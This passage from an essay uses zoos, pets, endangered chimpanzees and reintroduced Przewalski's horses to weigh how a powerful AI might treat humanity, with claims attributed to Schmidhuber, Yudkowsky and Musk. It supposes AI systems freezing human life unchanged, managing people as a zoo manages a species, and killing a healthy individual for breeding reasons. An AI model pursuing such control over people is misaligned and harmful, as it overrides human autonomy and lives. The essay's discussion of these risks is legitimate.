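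This is the most hopeful version of Schmidhuber's idea, but an AI attached to things as they are can keep them from changing, as museums do with paintings. Yudkowsky asked Patel whether an AI that kept humans "as we are right now" would make them relive the same day over and over. An AI that wanted to preserve the world it came from might stop people from curing cancer, or from having children who lived differently from their parents.

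### Reserves, zoos and pets

According to the Chinese site ifeng (2026), Musk said in the Isaacson interview that people don't generally go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, and that AI might have as little interest in controlling people. But IUCN lists chimpanzees as endangered, and Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues (2017) estimated that the western subspecies declined by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014. The people responsible wanted meat, timber, minerals and farmland, and hardly any of them were interested in controlling chimpanzees.

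Zoos protect animals from most of that. In a 2016 comparison of about 60 mammal species, Morgane Tidière and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent lived longer in zoos than in the wild. Elephants did worse in zoos in an earlier study, apparently because they lacked something that good food and veterinary care couldn't replace. Ros Clubb and colleagues (2008) found that female African elephants born in European zoos lived for a median of 17 years, compared with 56 years for those in a Kenyan national park when deaths caused by people were excluded.

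A zoo that wants to preserve a species has to manage which animals breed. In February 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because the European breeding programme already had enough animals with similar genes. Other zoos had offered to take him. The decision made sense for the programme, and the staff were not cruel or indifferent to giraffes. An AI that preserved humans as a species could have the same reason to kill a person.

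Pets usually have someone who cares about them individually, which most zoo animals can't count on. Dogs outnumber wolves by thousands to one, so by numbers alone, the wolves' descendants did very well by becoming useful and lovable to humans. But owners decide where their dogs live, and most American owners have them neutered. Even breeders who want pugs to exist and are fond of their own have given them faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

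Przewalski's horse, the last truly wild kind of horse, disappeared from Mongolia around 1969 and survived only in captivity. All the living animals descend from about a dozen ancestors. Zoos bred them for decades, and conservationists began returning them to Mongolia in 1992. Keeping a healthy herd in paddocks would have been cheaper and safer, and would have been enough for anyone who only wanted the species to exist or to study it. The conservationists released the horses because they wanted them to live in the wild.
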